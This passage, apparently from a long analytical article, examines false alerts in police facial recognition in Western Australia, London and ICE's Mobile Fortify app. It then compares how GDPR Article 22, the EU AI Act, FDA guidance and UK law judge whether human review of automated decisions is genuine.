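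| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% | 79 |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% | 122 |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | About 1% at most | 962 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | About 0.6% at most | 173 |
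| London railway stations, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% | 0 |

The two "at most" figures assume that each arrest followed a separate correct alert.

The railway trial had one of the lowest error rates per face, yet its only alert was wrong. One alert is far too few to estimate how often alerts are wrong, but the row shows that an officer can learn little from the per-face rate about whether an alert is correct. The station cameras used the same NEC algorithm as those in Western Australia. If people on the list had passed the station cameras as often as they passed the vans in Western Australia, and the software had detected them as often, the stations would have produced about 100 correct alerts. Either very few people on the list came through the stations or the software missed them.

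These figures don't show how many people on the lists walked past without an alert. Western Australia's police chose what they call a conservative threshold, which makes misses more likely. To measure misses, they would have to send people on a test list past the cameras.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia has another objection to the per-face rate. He says in Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) that the true error rate will be known only when the 122 people arrested have been to court, and would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. He is right that dividing by 1.38 million faces makes almost any number of errors look tiny. But a conviction depends on whether someone committed an offence, while the software only has to recognise them, so it can correctly identify someone whom a court later acquits.

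### The officer's check

Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that officers arrested none of the nine wrongly flagged people and that they spoke to each one and asked relevant questions. He compared this with what an officer would do if a member of the public pointed out a suspect.

Talking to the person therefore worked in all nine cases, but comparing the images on the screen apparently did not, since officers still approached all nine people. The operator, like an examiner in a police search, judges faces that the software picked for their similarity. Asking for a name or date of birth takes only a minute and provides new evidence.

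The comparison on the screen may still have stopped other false alerts, if police do not count the ones they dismissed there as incorrect. Police have not included the number of dismissed alerts in their results, and subtracting the other figures does not reveal it because they overlap. In the first week, 33 alerts led to 19 arrests and to contact with 21 registered sex offenders, so some people or alerts must appear in both counts. The force's equality assessment lists automation bias as something to review after each deployment, and the number of dismissed alerts would be a good place to start.

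In London, officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025. They spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none of them. In Croydon, police spoke to the one person wrongly flagged and then let them leave, according to Manx Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*.

Eight of the ten people in the first group were black. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, it would do so about once in 2,400 times. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because a false alert requires somebody on the list who looks similar. Ten cases are too few to tell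 whether the imbalance came from a fault in the software or from the choice of locations and names on the watchlist.

### Shaun Thompson

An earlier stop in London went much worse. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. These facts come from the summary of his later court case, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (High Court of Justice, 2026).

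In BBC's *Facial recognition tech mistook me for wanted man*, Thompson says officers told him he was wanted and, when he asked what for, replied "that's what we're here to find out". They let him go after about 30 minutes, once he had shown them a photograph of his passport. *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*, by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that supported his case, says he showed officers several identity documents. Thompson was the alleged victim in a case against his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *JR of Met’s Live Facial Recognition Policy dismissed*.

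A brother is about the hardest case for a check by eye, because the resemblance that misleads the software also misleads the officer. A first name and date of birth would normally tell the two men apart. An officer might reasonably want fingerprints as well, because a wanted man could give his brother's name or carry his documents. But the officers had no evidence against Thompson beyond his face, and they threatened him for refusing to give his fingerprints, although an innocent person may have good reasons not to hand over more biometric data.

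Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court and lost on 21 April 2026. The judges considered only whether the policy, which the force adopted in September 2024, gave officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras. They found that it limited deployments to crime and missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and places where intelligence suggested that a particular person would be. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues also stress that the question was narrow. The stop took place almost seven months before the force adopted the policy, and the ruling does not settle what an officer must accept as proof of identity. Thompson and Carlo have been raising money for an appeal.

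In November 2026, the British government announced plans for a law on police face recognition and an independent body that could pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. In Western Australia, the police are evaluating their own trial. The state's information commissioner, who oversees privacy, had no formal part in designing it, according to a July statement (OIC WA, 2026).

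### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), two agencies of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. A leaked email told ICE officers to use it on people whose identity they did not know, according to a timeline kept by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Officers can scan anyone they meet in an operation, and the app searches for that person in very large government databases rather than on a list of a few thousand people.

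The officer photographs the person's face, and the app sends the photograph to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which the agency built to check travellers at the border. If the service finds no match, the officer can capture fingerprints with the phone's camera, without touching the person, and the app compares them with a DHS database called IDENT. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, says IDENT has records on more than 270 million people. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that the app also searches Border Patrol's enforcement databases, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*.

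IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* reports that the app compares faces with about 200 million stored images. If it finds a match, it displays a name and date of birth and, for immigrants, an identification number and any deportation order. People cannot refuse the scan, and DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens and those that match nobody.

Fingerprints are the better check, and they could expose a false face match because they do not depend on what a face looks like. But in the procedure that DHS describes, officers take fingerprints only as a second attempt to identify someone when the face search has found nothing, so a false face match goes unchecked.

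Western Australia saw one false alert per 614 million comparisons. At that rate, searching 200 million images would return about one false match for every three scans. This is only an illustration, because ICE's threshold and error rate are not public and the 200 million images include repeated photographs of the same people. The danger is greatest for people who are not in the database, since any match they get is wrong. Stanley cites a government study in which photographs taken at border checkpoints caused difficulties for face recognition, and photographs taken on the street with a phone are likely to be worse.

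### "Definitive"

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials told the committee that an apparent match in Mobile Fortify is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He says they also told the committee that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is in the country illegally.

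This is Congressman Bennie Thompson's report of what officials said, and it is not known whether officers have written instructions that say the same. When 404 Media, a news site that has obtained many of the documents about the app, asked about face recognition in October 2025, DHS gave the general answer that it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", neither accepting nor disputing Thompson's account.

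In its privacy analysis, dated February 2025, DHS describes a more limited purpose, "identity verification during an ICE operation". It acknowledges that an officer might photograph a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. An officer who has verified someone's identity can tell whether he may stay in the country only if the government's record about him is correct and up to date. According to Stanley, a federal court ruled in 2019 that ICE's databases were too unreliable to provide probable cause for detaining people. An officer who treats a match as definitive is relying on both the face search and the record, and a birth certificate can give her a reason to doubt either.

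An officer should treat a birth certificate as evidence of citizenship but not as proof, because it usually has no photograph and someone could borrow or forge one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of the people whom the app lists as deportable really are, which makes the odds 19 to 1, and that citizens are 20 times as likely as deportable people to produce a convincing American birth certificate. Once a person shows one, the odds fall to about even. An officer who ignores the certificate is acting as if deportable people were as likely as citizens to produce one.

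DHS once had a rule much like Western Australia's. Its 2023 directive prohibited using face recognition as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement actions. Illinois and Chicago, which sued in January 2026 over the agencies' practices, say DHS rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025, some months before officers began using the app. By the time of the lawsuit, officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

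### Two wrong names in Oregon

During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, officers used the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify on a woman they had detained, and it returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media reported this in *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, citing testimony by a CBP official.

The two scans gave different names for the same woman, so the officers could tell from the results alone that at least one match was false. This should also have lowered their confidence in the other name, which came from the same software and the same face. Repeating a scan can show that the app is unreliable for a particular face, but two scans that agree are only weak evidence that it is right.

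A single case does not establish an error rate. The more than 100,000 uses could include a handful of errors like this one or thousands, and an officer who gets only one name may never learn that it was wrong.

### Jesus Gutiérrez

A scan can also help an innocent person. Jesus Gutiérrez, a 23-year-old American citizen, was walking home from a gym in Chicago when immigration agents stopped him. He told them he was a citizen but had no physical identification with him, so he looked for a digital copy on his phone. By his account, the agents put him in their car and handcuffed him before he could prove his citizenship. One of them then photographed his face. The result confirmed that he was a citizen, and they released him after driving him around for about an hour.

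Without the app, the agents might have held Gutiérrez longer. It was useful because they had already detained him without evidence that he was in the country illegally. Gutiérrez believes they picked him because he looks Mexican. If so, the scan corrected a mistake they could have avoided by not stopping him.

His release also depended on the databases containing a record of him, perhaps because he has a passport. A citizen who has never travelled abroad might get no match, or a match with somebody else, and would have to convince the agents some other way. Bennie Thompson says officials allow agents to believe the app over a birth certificate. If they did, the citizen would have little other evidence to offer.

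### Who has to produce the evidence

| Person or group | What police or agents asked for after stopping them | What ended the encounter | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine people in Western Australia | Answers to questions | The conversation | A conversation |
| Six people in London, year to September 2025 | A conversation with officers | Officers let them go | Under five minutes |
| Shaun Thompson, London | Proof of identity, then fingerprints | A photograph of his passport | About 30 minutes |
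| Jesus Gutiérrez, Chicago | Identification, then a face scan | The app's result | About an hour |

Western Australia's rule puts the burden on the police. An officer who has only an alert may ask questions, but needs something more before she can use her powers. In practice, the person stopped still bears some of the burden, because the quickest way to end the conversation is to say who he is and show a document. Most people can do that easily, and a wrongly flagged person loses a few minutes. That delay is tolerable if about 97% of alerts are right and the list contains people whom police have good reason to find, but less so for someone who is stopped repeatedly because he looks like a relative on the list.

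Shaun Thompson had to disprove the match, even though the force's cameras had misidentified him. He needed an agreed point at which the officers had to accept his evidence. A police force could decide in advance that a passport with a different name and date of birth ends the stop unless officers have a specific reason to think it is false. It could also require officers to say which person on the list they believe they have found, so that they can ask about details that differ, such as a tattoo.

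If Bennie Thompson's account is accurate, a person whom Mobile Fortify wrongly lists as deportable faces a heavier burden, because the officer may disregard even good evidence of citizenship. He then has to stay in custody until someone else reviews the case. In Gutiérrez's case, the agents also relied on the app rather than on what he told them, though its result happened to match his account.

Local police may soon be in the same position. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. CBP had already launched one for local officers in November 2025. After a scan, CBP's app displays an instruction either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let the person go. The officer sees no second photograph to compare and no record to question, and probably knows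 less about immigration papers than an ICE officer does.

The app could support a better check without much delay by displaying the stored photograph beside the new one and prompting for fingerprints after a face match as well as after a failed search. But a court has ruled in an ACLU case that police may not fingerprint people during brief street stops, even on reasonable suspicion, so an officer could ask for a document first and offer fingerprints as a choice.

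Nine senators wrote to ICE in September 2025 to ask how it uses the app and to urge it to stop. Stanley asks whether the agencies track the app's errors in the field at all. Such tracking is possible: the Metropolitan Police's report shows that the force counted its false alerts and recorded how long officers spoke to the people concerned. ICE could do the same for each scan that leads to a detention, and also record whether the app identified the person correctly.

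## How the law tells a decision from a suggestion

Western Australia's police wrote their own rule that an alert alone does not justify an arrest, while banks, clinics and employers in the European Union are bound by a general law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

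An institution may still make such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Legislation that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Decisions based on health data, or on biometric data that identify someone, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

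Because of the word "solely," it seems a company could easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output, or by saying that its software only advises and somebody else decides. The SCHUFA case tested the second approach.

### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, supplies credit scores that estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

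OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden after the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU's judgment in *Case C-634/21* (2023) held that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if it is based solely on automated processing, and if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the credit agency SCHUFA did this automatically. On the third condition, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a "determining role" and significantly affected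 OQ, the loan applicant.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about banks, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The same score might not count as one if a lender treated it as one consideration among several. This is awkward for a company with many customers, because the legal status of its scores depends on how those customers use them. *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, the page of a FernUniversität in Hagen research project led by Hannah Ruschemeier, says that Article 22 does not cover decision-support systems. After SCHUFA, a vendor cannot safely rely on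 calling its product decision support if its customers nearly always follow the output.

The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an institution can break it even if nobody complains. A scoring company then needs one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the CJEU has since built on the ruling in an Austrian case, where a mobile phone company refused a customer because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

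In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers who had low customer ratings or whom its system flagged for suspected fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber's software acted on the drivers directly, with no outside company in between. Uber has appealed.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR that include this article. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, says in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations cannot begin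 until the European Parliament has agreed its own.

### The clinic and the bank

If a breast clinic recalls every woman its software flags, and no radiologist reads the scans first, the flag determines every recall. That is a closer link than the one between SCHUFA's score and the banks' refusals. But a recall may not affect the woman significantly enough. It leads to an ultrasound or a biopsy, she may decline, and a doctor makes any diagnosis. A court could reasonably decide that this is much less serious than being refused a loan, but it could hardly decide that if the clinic began treatment based on the flag.

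If the software does not flag a woman who has cancer, her clear result matters far more than an unnecessary recall would. The SCHUFA reasoning seems to cover her too, since the software determined the outcome, but she has no refusal to contest and no reason yet to suspect a mistake.

If Article 22 applies, a contract with patients isn't enough to justify the clinic's system, because the system uses health data. The clinic could ask for explicit consent and have a radiologist read the scan of any woman who requests it.

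The bank in the other invented case does have a reviewer. The bank receives 10,000 online applications, 100 of them from impostors, and its software compares each applicant's face with the photograph on an identity document. The software fails 95 of the impostors and 198 (2%) of the 9,900 genuine applicants. An employee opens each of the 293 failed checks and clicks "reject".

Losing access to a bank account is significant, and the reviewer's click never changes the result. The CJEU's reasoning fits her case because the software's answer again determines what happens, though the court did not have to rule on an employee like her. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* takes a similar view of the safeguards that Article 22 requires, and considers a nominal review or routine approval unlikely to be enough. The reviewer needs enough information, and the authority and ability to depart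 from the recommendation. If the bank buys the check from another company, that company may be making the decision, as SCHUFA did, and may have to explain it to the applicant.

A high agreement rate, like an override rate in a hospital, proves little by itself. If the software had failed only three genuine applicants instead of 198, even a careful reviewer would have upheld nearly all of its fail results. So a court would need to know what the reviewer did before agreeing.

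### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 22 applies to decisions, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the systems people use when making them. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many in medicine, credit scoring and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively.

The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 names. The person must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build some safeguards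 into the system, and the deployer, the institution that uses it, can carry out others.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. They argue that it puts too much weight on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can enable a radiologist to be aware of the bias, for example, but it does not set her workload or decide whether she must justify every disagreement with the AI.

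The earlier experiments support them, since a video about the pitfalls of medical AI did not stop radiologists from following wrong suggestions. A provider could therefore explain automation bias clearly to every user and barely change how they review.

A defender of the Act could reply that awareness is only one item in the list, and that the article also requires effective oversight aimed at preventing or minimising risks, which a warning in a manual would not achieve by itself. The strength of this reply depends on how authorities check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether the oversight works.

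The provider's manual would probably pass a checklist. An experiment with planted errors would come much closer to answering Laux and Ruschemeier's point, but it would need many cases to be reliable.

### Two people for one face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a street camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The bank's check falls outside this rule because it only tests whether an applicant is the person he claims to be.

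Under Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). This makes the rule easier to follow, but the operator has usually seen the software's ranking before she compares the faces.

In the earlier police example, one examiner with a 30% error rate raised the share of correct names from 29% to 48%. A second examiner with the same error rate would raise it to 69% if her mistakes were unrelated to the first examiner's, but it would stay at 48% if she simply agreed with her colleague.

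The real figure would probably lie between the two, because the examiners would make some of the same mistakes. Even 69% is too low to justify an arrest. In Western Australia, two people had to confirm each alert, but officers still approached all nine people the cameras had wrongly flagged.

*Article 14* also lets EU or national lawmakers waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. This exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect, because police and border agencies have the most obvious uses for these searches. The agencies need a legal basis for skipping the second check and cannot simply decide that it takes too long.

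None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in biometrics, migration and access to essential services. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation. National Law Review names medical devices as an example of such products and law enforcement as a stand-alone use. A police face search would therefore come under Article 14 about eight months before software that reads mammograms.

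### When American software escapes device regulation

The possibility of review helps determine which medical software the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise clinicians. The FDA calls these exempt programs "non-device" decision support, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

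AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* stresses that a program must meet all four of the following criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, such as those from laboratory tests. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

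Software that scores mammograms or retinal photographs fails the criterion on images, however well its scores are explained. A plausible reason for this criterion is that doctors can check some kinds of advice much more easily than others. A doctor can look up the patient's age, kidney function and the published guideline behind a program's drug recommendation, but she cannot retrace how a program turned millions of pixels into a score of 93. A program that works only from a written radiology report would pass the criterion on images but would still have to meet the others.

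The current guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the output should include the individual patient's context.

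Under the FDA's earlier guidance, software for time-critical decisions automatically lost the exemption. The new guidance removes most of that language, and the agency will now consider time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether a clinician can really review the advice. National Law Review notes that one passage still contains the old position, perhaps by oversight. The change makes sense, because even a clear explanation is of little use to a doctor who has no time to read it.

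"Independently review" has a weaker meaning here than in the other cases. The clinician must be able to inspect the basis of the advice, but she need not use any other evidence. If a program recommends a drug because the patient's record wrongly lists normal kidney function, she can read the explanation, follow every step and still prescribe the wrong drug. The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a program does not fail it merely because a busy doctor ignores the explanation.

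A program that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still be authorised to work without a doctor. IDx-DR analyses images, so it is a device, and the FDA authorised it only after examining a trial of its accuracy. American law exempts some software because a clinician can review its recommendations, and otherwise requires the regulator to examine the software itself. It has no general prohibition like Article 22.

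### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

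A British company can now rely on its legitimate interests to justify many automated decisions, which Article 22 does not allow in the EU. It must tell people about these decisions and give them a way to contest the outcome, including a human review. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the rules remain stricter for special category data, which include health data and biometric data that identify someone. The invented clinic and bank would therefore gain less from the reform than a lender that uses only financial records.

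These rules cover significant decisions that lack meaningful human involvement. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* explains that the involvement must be active and genuine. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The bank's reviewer has that authority and clicks before the applicant hears anything, but her involvement isn't genuine because she confirms every failure without examining it.

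The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, published draft guidance on these rules in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026 and said a final version would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. The code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for further legislation that defines "meaningful".

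The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the definition of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. They also have a reason to interpret it broadly, because if a company can say that a person was meaningfully involved, the special safeguards for automated decisions do not apply, including the right to a human review afterwards.

A token reviewer can therefore leave someone worse off than no reviewer at all. A genuine applicant can ask for a person to look at his documents if the bank admits that its rejections are automatic, but he may never get that review if the bank persuades him that the employee's click was one. In the EU, Article 22 creates much the same incentive to present a token check as a review.

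### Existence, power, information and conduct

The tests would require an authority to examine different things, so an institution could satisfy some more easily than others with a reviewer who approves everything.

| Test | What it mainly examines | Could a reviewer who approves everything satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Conduct: how strongly the outcome depends on the software | Probably not |
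| AI Act Article 14, general duties | Power and information: whether she can understand, question and override the output | Possibly, if authorities check only the design |
| AI Act Article 14, remote biometric identification | Existence and competence: whether two qualified people confirm the match separately | On paper, if a second person does the same |
| US exemption for decision support | Information: whether the software is intended to let a clinician review its basis | Yes, because the exemption does not depend on her conduct |
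| UK meaningful human involvement | Power and conduct: whether she can change the outcome and is genuinely involved | Probably not, if the ICO looks beyond her authority |

An authority can learn what power a reviewer has from her job description, and what information she sees from the screen she uses. It is harder to establish what she did, especially from a single file. American courts face a similar difficulty over probable cause. Osorio v. Kilmer was easier than most cases because the judge had to assume that the detective had done nothing to corroborate the match.

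A large set of files can reveal much more. The GDPR makes an organisation responsible for showing that it complies with data protection principles, including lawfulness, so the bank cannot wait for an applicant to prove that nobody reviewed the result. If the bank has tested its software, it knows that about two-thirds of the failed checks belong to genuine applicants. A working review should have overturned about 198 of the 293 failures. If the log contains 293 rejections and no requests for a second document, the bank will find it very hard to argue that its employee made the decisions.
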